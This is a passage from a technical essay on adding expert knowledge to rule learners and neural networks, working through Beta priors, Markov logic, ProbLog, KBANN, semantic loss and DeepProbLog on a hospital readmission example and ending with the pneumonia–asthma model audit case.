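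More data can't correct this, because PLD follows the most probable law and no law can have a probability above 1. Even if the program learned that N, A → R has a probability of 0.95, it would still follow the doctor's rule. If a learned law about readmission reached a probability of 1, the two would tie and the program would make no prediction. The hospital can protect itself by counting the exceptions to each certain rule before adding it and at regular intervals afterwards, since even one exception means that either the rule or a record is wrong.

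*Learning with Confidence* (2025) separates two quantities that are easy to confuse: how probable a statement is, and how much confidence we have in it when we learn it. If we learn a statement with full confidence, we accept it completely and irreversibly. With a lower confidence α, we move only part of the way:

new belief = (1 − α) × old belief + α × belief if the statement is true

Suppose Nikita knows a patient was admitted before, so the risk is 0.40. A neighbour says the patient lives alone, which would raise the risk to 0.60. If Nikita gives the neighbour's statement a confidence of 0.5, the new estimate is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.50.

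An expert's rule in PLD has only one number, its probability. The program would treat a probability of 0.70 the same way whether it came from a doctor who has followed thousands of patients or from one who is guessing.

### How an uncertain rule affects the learned laws

Suppose a doctor estimates that 70 per cent of patients with an earlier admission will return, and adds the rule A → R with a probability of 0.70. The actual share in the hospital table is 0.40.

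If the doctor adds A → R before the search, the search no longer learns A, L → R. That rule has a probability of 0.60, which is lower than that of its sub-rule A → R, so it doesn't meet the definition of a law. If the doctor adds A → R after the search, A, L → R stays in the list but is never used for a prediction, because A → R also applies to those patients and has a higher probability. Oleg's stated risk is 0.70 either way, although 60 of the 100 patients like him returned. Adding the rule afterwards at least lets a reader see that the two rules give different probabilities.

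The doctor's rule does not change the prediction for Vera, because ¬L → ¬R has a probability of 0.83. If the doctor had estimated 0.85, PLD would predict that Vera and the 199 other patients like her would all return, although only 60 of the 200 did. The total errors on the 1,000 patients would rise from 180 to 260.

Overestimates also have more influence than underestimates. If the program keeps both the learned version of A → R (0.40) and the doctor's version, it always uses the higher number. A doctor's estimate of 0.70 is therefore used instead of the value learned from 300 patient records, but an estimate of 0.20 has no effect. If five doctors each add an estimate, the program still uses the highest number.

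Gavrilin and Mantsivoda's prediction method would catch some of these conflicts. When only one of several outcomes can occur, it accepts the most probable one only if its probability exceeds every rival's by a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.20, the program would make no prediction for Vera, because 0.83 exceeds 0.70 by only 0.13, and Nikita would have to decide. The margin would make no difference for Oleg, because no law predicts that he will stay out of hospital.

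### Weighing an opinion against the records

A better approach is to state how many patients the expert's opinion is worth. Suppose a doctor estimates that 90 per cent of patients with some condition return, and the hospital treats this opinion as equivalent to 20 cases. It then counts as 18 imaginary patients who returned and 2 who did not. If k of n real patients return, the combined estimate is

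(18 + k) ÷ (20 + n)

Statisticians call this a Beta prior. A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a share p with a curve proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, where a and b here are the numbers of imaginary patients with and without the outcome. Its average is a ÷ (a + b), and each real patient adds 1 to a or b.

If 60 of 100 real patients return, the estimate is 78 ÷ 120 = 0.65. If 3 of 5 return, it is 21 ÷ 25 = 0.84. The share in the data is 0.60 both times, but the doctor's opinion raises the estimate much more when there are only five patients. The next table shows how the estimate depends on the weight of the opinion.

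| Weight of the doctor's 0.90 | After 3 of 5 return | After 60 of 100 return |
|---|---|---|
| No weight | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 cases | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 20 cases | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 100 cases | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited | 0.90 | 0.90 |

PLD treats every expert rule as in the last row.

Doctors may find it hard to say how many cases their opinion should count for, but they can give a range for the true share. A weight of 20 cases means being 95 per cent sure that the true share is between about 0.74 and 0.99. If a doctor thinks that range is too narrow, the weight should be lower.

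The same calculation corrects the rule that blocked A, L → R. If the doctor's 0.70 is given the weight of 20 cases, it counts as 14 returning patients out of 20. Adding these to the 120 out of 300 in the records gives A → R a probability of 134 ÷ 320, or 0.42, so A, L → R is a law again and Oleg's risk is 0.60. The doctor's opinion would need the weight of at least 600 cases to block the law.

The doctor's opinion should not come from treating the patients in the table, because the calculation would then count them twice. The significance test also has to exclude the imaginary patients, or a strong enough opinion could make any rule significant.

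An average can also hide a serious disagreement. The doctor who said 0.90 with a weight of 20 cases thought there was less than 1 chance in 1,000 that the true share was below 0.60. After seeing 60 of 100 patients return, the hospital should ask why the doctor expected so many more, instead of just reporting the average of 0.65. The reason may be a fact the table leaves out. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) describes such a case in breast cancer diagnosis. A rule from the data linked the density and volume of calcifications to cancer, while a radiologist's similar rule also required an irregular shape. The data alone could not confirm that extra condition.

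### Expert rules as suggestions for the search

An expert can also propose a rule without giving it a probability. The program first tests the rule, then computes its probability from the records.

*From Guess2Graph* (2025) takes a similar approach to finding causal connections between variables. An expert's guesses influence the order in which the program runs its statistical tests. The program tends to start with the pairs the expert thinks are least likely to be connected, so that it can eliminate false connections early. Every test keeps some chance of coming next, so the method keeps its theoretical guarantees even if the expert is wrong. If the expert is equally unsure about every connection, the program behaves like the standard version.

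An expert could give PLD S, T → R as a starting point, and PLD would find that law even with a search depth of 1. Suggestions would also help if PLD kept only a limited number of rules at each level, as Demin and Ponomaryov propose for a future version. A bad suggestion would then take the place of another rule, but it could not give a rule a false probability.

An expert's suggestion can also help keep a true law that would be rejected after correction for multiple tests. L → R fails the significance test after Bonferroni correction in a search of rules with up to two predicates, but passes easily if a doctor names it in advance and the hospital tests it separately. This works only if the doctor has not looked at the data first.

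### Weights in Markov logic and probabilities in ProbLog

Markov logic gives each rule a weight and allows every rule to have exceptions. The probability of a possible situation is proportional to e raised to the sum of the weights of the rules that the situation satisfies. If A → R is the only rule and has weight w, a patient with an earlier admission returns with probability

eʷ ÷ (1 + eʷ)

The doctor's estimate of 0.70 corresponds to a weight of about 0.85. A certain rule has an infinite weight, so situations that violate it have zero probability.

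When several rules apply, the calculation combines their weights. Suppose we convert the probabilities of the learned laws into weights in the same way. For Vera, the doctor's rule A → R (0.85) competes with ¬L → ¬R (1.61), and her risk is e⁰·⁸⁵ ÷ (e⁰·⁸⁵ + e¹·⁶¹), or 0.32. This is very close to the actual 0.30 only by luck, because the doctor's estimate was far too high. For Oleg, the doctor's rule and A, L → R (0.41) both support readmission. Together they give a risk of 0.78, which is higher than either rule's probability because the calculation treats them as separate pieces of evidence.

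To avoid this, a program can fit all the weights to the data together. *CLARK* (2026) does this for rules from three automatic learners, using a related language called LP-MLN. The learners produced very different numbers of rules, and the fitted weights put all the rules on one scale. An expert could be a fourth source of rules, but fitting would replace the expert's number with one from the data. A fitted weight also depends on all the other rules, so Nikita could not check it by counting patients.

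ProbLog is a programming language in which rules have probabilities instead of weights. It combines overlapping rules by noisy-or, so it can count the same patients several times. If the doctor adds A → R (0.70) to the learned laws A, L → R (0.60) and L → R (0.25), Oleg's risk is 1 − 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.91. A doctor who thinks this risk is too high can't lower it by adding another rule about readmission.

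*CountTRuCoLa* (2025), a rule learner that forecasts events, limits the overcounting by using only the few strongest rules and giving each one less weight than the one before it. If each rule counts half as much as the previous one, Oleg's risk falls to 1 − 0.30 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.25 × 0.25), or 0.80. This is still well above 0.60, and somebody also has to choose the reduction factor.

Gentili explains that programs that learn probabilistic logic rules usually divide the work into structure learning, which finds the rules, and parameter learning, which estimates their probabilities. An expert can therefore write the rules and have the program learn the probabilities from data. This suits doctors who know which facts matter but can't estimate probabilities reliably.

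### Background knowledge in inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming starts from rules that experts have written and looks for missing ones. Given background knowledge B, positive examples and negative examples, the learner searches for a set of rules H such that B and H together account for the positive examples and none of the negative ones. In the basic version, the learner treats the background knowledge as certain, so it builds on any mistake in it.

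Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models*, extend the method to uncertain rules. Their example concerns a pregnant patient who is vomiting and two possible medicines. The experts supply these rules:

- Medicine A relieves vomiting (0.7).
- Medicine B relieves vomiting (0.6).
- A doctor prescribes B to a vomiting patient who has not taken A (1).
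- Medicine A causes malnutrition in pregnancy (0.7).
- Medicine B causes malnutrition in pregnancy (0.1).

These numbers are degrees of certainty, and the experts could use words such as "slightly" and "highly" instead. A conclusion is only as certain as the least certain rule or fact in the chain that leads to it. If several chains lead to the same conclusion, it takes the certainty of the most certain chain.

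The program also receives two examples of correct outcomes. In one, the patient takes A, with relief at 0.7 and malnutrition at 0.7. In the other, the patient takes B, with relief at 0.6 and malnutrition at 0.1. The experts' rules can't produce the first outcome, because none of them ever leads to a prescription for A. The learner fills the gap with the rule "prescribe A to a vomiting patient who has not taken B". (Hu and colleagues write that the original rules produce neither outcome, but by their own definitions they already produce the second.)

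Experts can use "not" to write exceptions into their rules. A doctor could write "a patient with an earlier admission returns, unless the patient lives with others", and the rule would no longer apply to Vera. But the strongest applicable rule still determines how certain a conclusion is, so an expert's exaggerated number causes the same problem as in PLD. The method also only compares degrees of certainty, so they don't combine with patient counts the way a Beta prior does.

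Hu and colleagues prove that their algorithms find correct solutions whenever they exist. They tested their software only on randomly generated programs without degrees of certainty, and it did better than ILASP, an established learner. The tests therefore do not show how well the method works with real medical opinions.

### Priors about which genes matter

Experts often know which measurements are likely to matter, but not how much. This is common in the search for biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease, such as the activity of a gene. A study may measure thousands of genes in fewer than a hundred patients, so by chance, many unrelated genes will seem to predict the disease.

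*A review of multi-omics integration techniques across five machine learning method families* describes how Bayesian methods use outside knowledge. Each gene starts with a probability of being relevant, which is higher if earlier research has linked the gene to the disease. The data then raise or lower that probability. Suppose the data are ten times as likely if a gene is relevant as if it is not. A gene that started at 0.50 rises to 0.91, while one that started at 0.05 rises only to 0.34.

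In *Tunable structure priors for Bayesian rule learning for knowledge integrated biomarker discovery*, Balasubramanian and Gopalakrishnan (2018) apply this idea to rules. Bayesian rule learning searches for a network of connections between genes and the disease, then converts the best network into if-then rules. An earlier version was at least as accurate as three other rule learners on 24 biomedical datasets, according to *Learning Parsimonious Classification Rules from Gene Expression Data Using Bayesian Networks*.

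The 2018 version adds a structure prior, which raises the score of networks that contain the connections an expert expects. A number λ controls the strength of the prior. In a common form of such priors, each expected connection in a network multiplies the network's prior probability by e^λ. A wrong prior can bring an irrelevant gene into the model, but the rules' cut-offs and probabilities still come from the cancer data.

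The real dataset in Balasubramanian and Gopalakrishnan's study came from 60 lung cancer patients, all women who had never smoked. Of the settings they tried, λ = 8 gave the highest average ROC-AUC. If their λ works in the common way, each expected connection multiplies a model's prior weight by about 3,000, which is a very strong prior. Choosing the best of several settings on 60 patients also tends to make a method look better than it is. The resulting rule model includes EGFR, a gene with a well-known role in lung cancer. That makes the model plausible, but if the prior favoured EGFR, its appearance in the rules is weak evidence that the data support including it.

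Other priors, such as those in Bayesian rule lists, contain no medical knowledge and only favour short models. *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2017) lets users set such priors for rule sets.

### Medical knowledge from a language model

Experts are expensive, so researchers have started to ask language models for the same kind of knowledge. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, use one to write and revise a set of medical rules. Their method works like this:

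1. A statistical program summarises each column of the training data and tests its connection with the outcome.
2. A language model sees the column names and a description of the task, but no patient data. For each column, it gives the expected connection with the outcome, a medical reason, a suggested cut-off and a confidence of high, medium or low.
3. The language model combines both summaries and writes the rules as a short Python program.
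4. It then revises the program in small steps. At each step, it sees a sample of wrongly classified patients, including some whom the previous version classified correctly.
5. The method keeps every working version and selects the one that does best on separate validation data.

The finished program makes predictions without the language model. Xu and colleagues tested it on two main datasets. The first was from UK Biobank, a large British health study, where the task was to predict depression from blood measurements. The second was CCID, a private database of critical care patients. Half of the test patients in each had the outcome, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The table shows how accuracy changed when the researchers removed the medical knowledge, the statistics or both. Each figure is an average of three runs.

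| Dataset and training records | Neither | Medical knowledge only | Statistics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, 10 | 50.3% | 55.6% | 52.6% | 53.3% |
| Depression, 100 | 51.1% | 52.9% | 56.1% | 54.8% |
| Depression, 1,000 | 53.1% | 51.5% | 57.3% | 58.3% |
| Depression, 3,000 | 52.5% | 54.7% | 58.5% | 56.1% |
| Critical care, 10 | 57.0% | 58.3% | 57.1% | 64.1% |
| Critical care, 100 | 66.7% | 61.8% | 66.5% | 70.0% |
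| Critical care, 1,000 | 55.8% | 59.4% | 70.7% | 70.8% |
| Critical care, 3,000 | 55.4% | 62.9% | 71.2% | 70.5% |

On the critical care data, adding medical knowledge to the statistics raised accuracy by 7 points with 10 training records and by 3.5 with 100. With 1,000 or more, it changed accuracy by less than one point. The influence of a Beta prior likewise shrinks as data from more patients are added. On the depression data, the effect was small and sometimes negative, perhaps because the language model had little information about how these blood measurements relate to depression.

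Xu and colleagues emphasise a different measure, F1, which combines the share of ill patients that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 is misleading here because a program that labels everybody as ill scores 0.667 on these balanced tests, higher than any score they report for their method on the depression data. The method looks less favourable on accuracy. With 10 critical care records, the method scored 64.1 per cent, against 58.2 for the best of ten other methods. With 3,000, it scored 70.5 against 75.8 for the best alternative, and on the depression data it was more than 12 points behind.

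The method also did well when one outcome was very rare in the training data. With 1,000 critical care records and 50 negative cases for every positive one, it was 67.5 per cent accurate, and no other method exceeded 54 per cent. But the comparison is uneven, because the language model was instructed not to give almost everybody the same prediction, while the other methods had no correction for the imbalance and used a fixed cut-off of 0.5.

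In a third experiment, the researchers replaced one set of sepsis criteria with a newer set and gave each method 40 new records to adapt. The revised rules had the highest F1 of the seven methods (0.685) but the lowest accuracy (58.9 per cent), because they flagged 89 per cent of the positive cases but also 71 per cent of the negative ones.

Relying on the language model's medical knowledge often seems to cause false alarms. With 1,000 critical care records and no statistics, the rules correctly cleared only 29 per cent of the negative cases, compared with 79 per cent for rules based on statistics alone. In one example that used both sources, the first version cleared about 15 per cent, and later revisions had to correct it. The rate also varied with the language model. On the depression data, rules by GPT-5.5 cleared 19 per cent of the negative cases and rules by Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared 50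 per cent.

Xu and colleagues argue that repeated testing protects the rules from a language model's inventions, because a bad cut-off will cause visible errors. This works for mistakes that cause many errors in the training data. The automatic checks test only whether the program runs and has the right format, and nobody verifies the medical reasons that the language model writes next to each rule. A false reason can therefore remain next to a cut-off that happens to work. The protection is also weakest with very few records, where the medical knowledge helped most, because testing on ten patients can't reveal many mistakes.

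A hospital could reduce this risk by using the language model only to suggest predicates and cut-offs for PLD. A bad suggestion could still waste time or produce a false discovery, but each law's probability would be estimated from the hospital's own patient data.

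## Adding the same knowledge to a neural network

Researchers have built expert rules into neural networks since at least 1989, although Demin and Ponomaryov present the ability to take in such rules as an advantage of PLD over black boxes. The survey *Informed Machine Learning* (2019) found that researchers mostly add the rules through the structure of the network or the way it learns.

Suppose a doctor wants the hospital's network to satisfy the rule H → ¬R, "a patient discharged to a hospice is not readmitted". There are at least four ways to add the rule, and only some guarantee that the trained network satisfies it.

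### Building the network from rules

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, described KBANN, a program that turns rules into a network and then trains it. Each conclusion becomes a neuron, and the conditions become its inputs. KBANN's rules can't have negative conclusions, so the doctor would write the hospice rule as an exception:

A, L, ¬H → R

KBANN gives each positive condition a weight of 4 and each negated one a weight of −4. It then subtracts (P − ½) × 4 from the total, where P is the number of positive conditions. The neuron's output is

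1 ÷ (1 + e^−(4A + 4L − 4H − 6))

Oleg has had an earlier admission and lives alone. Before training, the network outputs 0.88 if he goes home and 0.12 if he goes to a hospice, so it gives the same yes-or-no answers as the rule.

KBANN then adds connections for facts that the rules leave out and trains the whole network on the records. Training can change the hospice weight, so the hospice rule is not guaranteed to hold afterwards. If the weight changed from −4 to −1, Oleg's output in the hospice would be 0.73. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) notes that KBANN often corrupts its initial rules. Towell and Shavlik describe a penalty for moving weights away from their initial values, but it only discourages such changes, and they did not use it in these experiments.

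The freedom to break rules also made KBANN useful. One test was to recognise promoters, short DNA sequences that come before genes. The rules from the biological literature recognised none of the 53 promoters in the data. After training, KBANN made fewer errors than six methods that learned from examples alone. It needed about 15 examples to come within five percentage points of its final error rate, while an ordinary network needed more than 50.

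On a second DNA task, with over 2,000 training examples, KBANN was two points worse than an ordinary network, perhaps because the rules hindered its learning. *Connectionist Theory Refinement* reports that KBANN is good at discarding unnecessary rules but does worse when the expert has left out necessary ones.

### Adding a penalty

Instead of changing the network's structure, a programmer can change what training rewards. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, proposed the penalty

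semantic loss = −log Σ [Π pᵢ × Π (1 − pᵢ)]

The sum runs over every combination of outputs that obeys the rule. Within each combination, the first product covers the outputs that are true and the second covers those that are false. The whole sum is the probability of obeying the rule if each output were true or false independently, with the probability pᵢ that the network gives it. Training then minimises

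ordinary loss + w × semantic loss

where the programmer chooses the weight w.

If the records show who went to a hospice, the penalty is simple to calculate. A hospice patient with a predicted risk of 0.30 satisfies the rule with probability 0.70, so the penalty is −log 0.70, or about 0.36 with natural logarithms. At a risk of 0.05, the penalty falls to about 0.05. Other patients can't break the rule, so their penalty is zero.

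Now suppose the network has to predict the hospice discharge as well, and gives it a probability of 0.60 and readmission 0.30. Three combinations obey the rule:

0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.82

The penalty is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. The network can reduce it by predicting a lower risk of readmission, but also by predicting fewer hospice discharges, which the doctor did not intend.

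The penalty doesn't guarantee obedience either. Suppose the records contain 100 hospice patients, 3 of whom returned, and the network gives all 100 the same risk. The risk that minimises the combined loss is

3 ÷ (100 + 100w)

This is 0.03 without the penalty, 0.015 with w = 1 and 0.003 with w = 9, and it never reaches zero. The penalty has the same effect as adding 100w imaginary hospice patients who stayed out of hospital, so it works much like a doctor's opinion expressed as a number of cases.

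Xu and colleagues tested the penalty on problems with deliberately difficult rules. In one, a network had to find the shortest path through a small grid with some connections missing, and the penalty raised the share of valid paths from 7 to 70 per cent. In another, the network had to rank types of sushi by a person's preferences, and the share of valid rankings rose from 3 to 55 per cent. Even with the penalty, 30 per cent of the paths and 45 per cent of the rankings broke the rules.

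The penalty can also use data from patients whose outcomes are not yet known, because checking the rule does not require the outcome. Xu and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits, only 100 of which had labels. The rule that each picture shows exactly one digit raised accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 per cent. When every picture had a label, the rule made practically no difference.

### Making violation impossible

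For a guarantee, the programmer can put the rule after the network's last layer. If r is the network's own estimate and H is 1 for hospice patients and 0 for everyone else, the final prediction is

risk = r × (1 − H)

A hospice patient's risk is then zero, whatever the weights are. If the network also estimates the probability h of a hospice discharge, the final layer can cap the risk at 1 − h, so the network could never assign both events probabilities above 50 per cent. With h = 0.60 and r = 0.70, for example, the layer would lower the risk to 0.40. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) mentions CCN+, a more general layer that makes all outputs comply with a set of rules.

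Monotonicity is a weaker constraint. It could require that discharge to a hospice never raises the predicted risk when everything else stays the same. A network meets this requirement if the weights on the connections from H are zero or negative, the weights in later layers are zero or positive, and the activation functions never decrease. But a network that lowered Oleg's risk from 0.60 to 0.55 would meet this requirement and still break the doctor's rule.

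Like a certain rule in PLD, a guarantee is harmful if the rule has exceptions, because the network can't learn from hospice patients who return to hospital. During training, though, the usual logarithmic loss becomes infinite when something happens that the network gave zero probability, so even one such patient in the records would reveal the problem. Programs that replace zero with a tiny number to avoid infinite losses would hide it.

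### Joining a network to a logic program

The final layer is easy to write when the table has a hospice column. If the information is only in the discharge letters, a network must first extract it. DeepProbLog combines such a network with a program in ProbLog, a language for probabilistic rules. The network estimates the probability of each concept, here "hospice", and the program uses its rules to derive conclusions from these probabilities.

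Suppose the program says that patients with A and L return with probability 0.60 unless they went to a hospice. If the network reads Oleg's letter and gives "hospice" a probability of 0.90, his risk is

0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06

The whole calculation is differentiable, so training can trace an error in the prediction back to the network's weights. If Oleg returns, training lowers the network's hospice estimate for letters like his, without anyone having to label the letters.

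DeepProbLog guarantees that a patient has no risk if the network gives the hospice discharge a probability of 1, but not that the network reads the letter correctly. If the network gave "hospice" a probability of only 0.05, Oleg's risk would be 0.57 even if the letter named the hospice.

The calculation can also become very long, because it adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to an answer. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations. DeepProbLog looks for a compact formula with the same result, but there isn't always one.

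*DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses a network to guide the search for proofs. To prove that Oleg will return, the program replaces this goal with the conditions of a rule, then replaces those conditions in turn, until only known facts remain. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next goal. The probability of a proof is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the probability of the answer is the sum of the probabilities of all its proofs. Training rewards proofs of true statements and penalizes proofs of false ones.

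DeepProofLog's rules can't contain "not", so the doctor would add the condition "discharged home" to every rule about readmission. There would then be no proof of readmission for a hospice patient, so the probability of readmission would be zero whatever the network had learned.

The main test was adding two long numbers written as pictures of digits. The program contained the rules of addition, and the training data gave only the sums. The table shows the share of completely correct sums for DeepProofLog and two earlier systems. "Timed out" means that training took more than 24 hours.

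| Digits in each number | 4 | 15 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProofLog, exact | 94.0% | 80.8% | 37.8% | 23.2% | 6.0% |
| DeepProofLog, approximate | 93.5% | 76.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSoftLog | 93.5% | 77.1% | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| EXAL | 91.8% | 73.3% | timed out | timed out | timed out |

Adding two 100-digit numbers requires reading 200 digits, so the exact version's 37.8 per cent accuracy would mean reading about 99.5 per cent of the digits correctly if the errors were independent. But the exact version works only if the number of different goals stays manageable, as it does in addition. The approximate version, meant for larger problems, finished training on the long numbers but got every sum wrong.

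Jiao and colleagues also tested the approximate version of DeepProofLog on collections of linked facts, where the task was to rank a true statement above 200 false ones. The score is the average of 1 ÷ the true statement's rank, so a perfect system gets 1. On family relationships, DeepProofLog scored 0.986, compared with 0.968 for RotatE, a purely numerical method. On links between word meanings, the scores were 0.834 and 0.833.

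DeepProofLog can show a proof for its answers, for example that one person is another's uncle because he is the uncle of that person's brother. But in these tests it started from RotatE's scores and adjusted them. If a hospital used it this way, a statement without any proof might still get a high score, and the guarantee would no longer cover the final prediction.

### Correct answers from wrong concepts

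A network can follow a rule and still learn the wrong meaning for the concepts in it. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. In their example, a self-driving car must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light, but the training data show only whether the car should stop. A network that reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian will always stop correctly.

Such mistakes are possible because the rule treats the two concepts alike. A street can have a pedestrian, a red light, both or neither. To make every stopping decision correctly, the network must report "neither" correctly, but it can report each of the other three situations as any of the three. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to label the situations, only one of which is correct. More data of the same type would not help, since all 27 lead to the same stopping decisions. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning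 Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) likewise traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules.

The error becomes dangerous when someone changes the rules. For example, if the new rules let an ambulance pass red lights in an emergency, the same network could drive it into a pedestrian.

The hospital could have a similar problem. Patients rarely return after a routine cataract operation, so the network can improve its predictions by labelling some of them as hospice patients. Nikita would then read that a healthy patient will stay out of hospital because they were discharged to a hospice. This can't happen if staff record hospice discharges in a column, because the network doesn't have to learn the concept.

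In the latest version of their overview (August 2026), Marconato and colleagues find that shortcuts occur in many standard tests and that networks are often very confident about the wrong concepts. Measuring accuracy can't reveal the problem, but before training, a developer can estimate how many shortcuts are possible or check whether the rules allow any.

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. For example, Nikita could mark which letters mention a hospice. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces this work with prototypes. People label a few examples of each concept, and the network assigns each new case to the concept with the most similar examples. This helps if the concepts form clearly separate groups.

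Better training examples can also help. Suppose a network learns to read digits from just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Marconato and colleagues are wrong that adding the products, 20 and 6, leaves only the correct reading, because swapping 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 changes neither the sums nor the products. Their other suggestion, adding the sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, does work because it determines the 5, then the 4 and the 3, and finally the 2.

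When shortcuts remain, a developer can train five to ten networks in a way that favors different interpretations of the concepts. Concepts on which the networks disagree are suspect, so people can label those first. No remedy is reliable in every case. Marconato and colleagues list four that researchers have tried on real driving images, including concept labels and prototypes, and none removed all the shortcuts.

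### Finding, changing and withdrawing the rule

Neural networks can therefore take in expert knowledge, so Demin and Ponomaryov's contrast is wrong as stated. But if the rule stops being true, the hospital needs to find and remove it.

| Technique | Where the rule is after training | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| KBANN | spread over weights that training has changed | retrain |
| Penalty | only in the training program | retrain without the penalty |
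| Final layer | in a separate line of code | delete the line |
| DeepProbLog or DeepProofLog | in a readable program | edit the program |
| PLD | in the list of rules | delete the rule |

Finding the rule in a trained KBANN network requires a separate method. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik extract readable rules from the network and report that these are about as accurate as the network. Deleting an extracted rule would not change the network, but the hospital could use the edited rules instead of the network.

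Deleting the final layer takes seconds, but the network's predictions for hospice patients may then be useless. The layer set every hospice patient's risk to zero whatever the network calculated, so training never corrected the network's own estimates for them. The hospital would still have to retrain the network to get sensible predictions for these patients.

With DeepProbLog, the doctor could replace the rule with a new one, such as "20 per cent of hospice patients return". The new predictions would be reasonable immediately, provided that the network's "hospice" label correctly identifies hospice patients. If the network also applies the label to cataract patients, they would get a 20 per cent risk too.

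Once the doctor deletes the rule, PLD uses the learned laws, whose probabilities already come from the records. This works only if the doctor added the rule after the search. If the rule was there from the start, it may have prevented the search from finding longer laws, and the hospital would have to repeat the search.

PLD keeps the advantage that people can find and delete what it has learned as easily as what a doctor has added. When a network works with separate rules, people can find and delete only the rules this easily, and what the network learned from the records is still in its weights.

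## Auditing a model by reading its laws

In the mid-1990s, a research group in Pittsburgh wanted to find out which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. One of its programs learned the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home people whose survival depended on that treatment.

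### The pneumonia project

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe the rule learner in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. They had records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11 per cent of whom died. When rules conflicted, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side and followed the higher total. It was penalised more for calling patients low-risk if they then died than for calling survivors high-risk. When the first penalty was 30 times the second, the program called 35 per cent of the test patients low-risk, and 1 per cent of those died. Overall accuracy was only 45 per cent because the program also called most of the survivors high-risk, but the doctors cared more about the deaths.

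The records covered only hospital patients. Ambrosino and colleagues point out that their method therefore assumes that patients who rarely die in hospital would not die more often at home, but this is not true of asthma patients.

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight models on the same records in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The neural network had about 600 weights, and the rule models had between 90 and 427 rules. Cooper and colleagues note that it is difficult to see what a trained network has learned, or to add medical knowledge to it. Neither paper prints the asthma rule, so the story depends on the later account by Caruana, who took part in the project.

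According to that account, the network was a strong candidate for a clinical trial, but the group decided that it was too risky for real patients. The network had presumably learned the same asthma pattern as the rule learner. The group knew how to fix this, for example by removing the asthma column or retraining without asthma patients, but the network might also have learned dangerous patterns that nobody knew about. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive care, the network might have learned to send them home. The group chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

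Caruana and colleagues do not report testing whether the network had learned the asthma pattern. They could have found out by running it twice on each patient, once with asthma and once without, and could have done the same for each of the other 45 variables. This would have revealed many dangerous effects of single variables, but 46 variables also form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples, and somebody would have to judge the results.

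Choosing a readable model over the neural network may have sacrificed less accuracy than Caruana and colleagues suggest. They report a ROC-AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. These figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which compares 11 models trained on 1,601 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. In that study, a model with 35 rules scored 0.851 and the network 0.863, a difference that was not statistically significant. Logistic regression had scored 0.828 with only 1,200 training patients, so its fall to 0.774 may have come from how it selected variables. On this dataset, the group could have used readable rules and lost almost no accuracy.

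In the 2005 study, the network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, 5 of whom died or became severely ill. Doctors had sent 280 patients home, with the same number of bad outcomes. Cooper and colleagues calculated that following the network could save almost $1.5 billion a year in the United States. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and the calculation assumes they would have done just as well at home.

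Two decades after the original project, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with an additive model, the same kind of model as EBM. It scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The model learned the asthma pattern again, and it also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients too had received earlier or more intensive care. The heart rate curve also revealed a problem in the data, where no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120 because the database stored every normal value as zero.

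### An audit step by step

Demin and Ponomaryov argue that people can analyse a finished set of laws, but they don't describe an audit. For a PLD model, it could go like this:

1. Write down which decision the model will support, and whether that decision could change the care that kept past patients well.
2. List every law with its coverage, its probability and the number of patients whose prediction it decides.
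3. Mark the laws that contain a forbidden predicate or a proxy for one.
4. Ask experts what they expect for each premise, without showing them the probability.
5. Look for the cause of each large disagreement.
6. Correct the data, or edit or delete the law, and record the reason.
7. Run the model again, and examine the patients whose predictions have changed.

For the hospital table, the second step gives this list:

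| Law | Coverage | Probability | Patients it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
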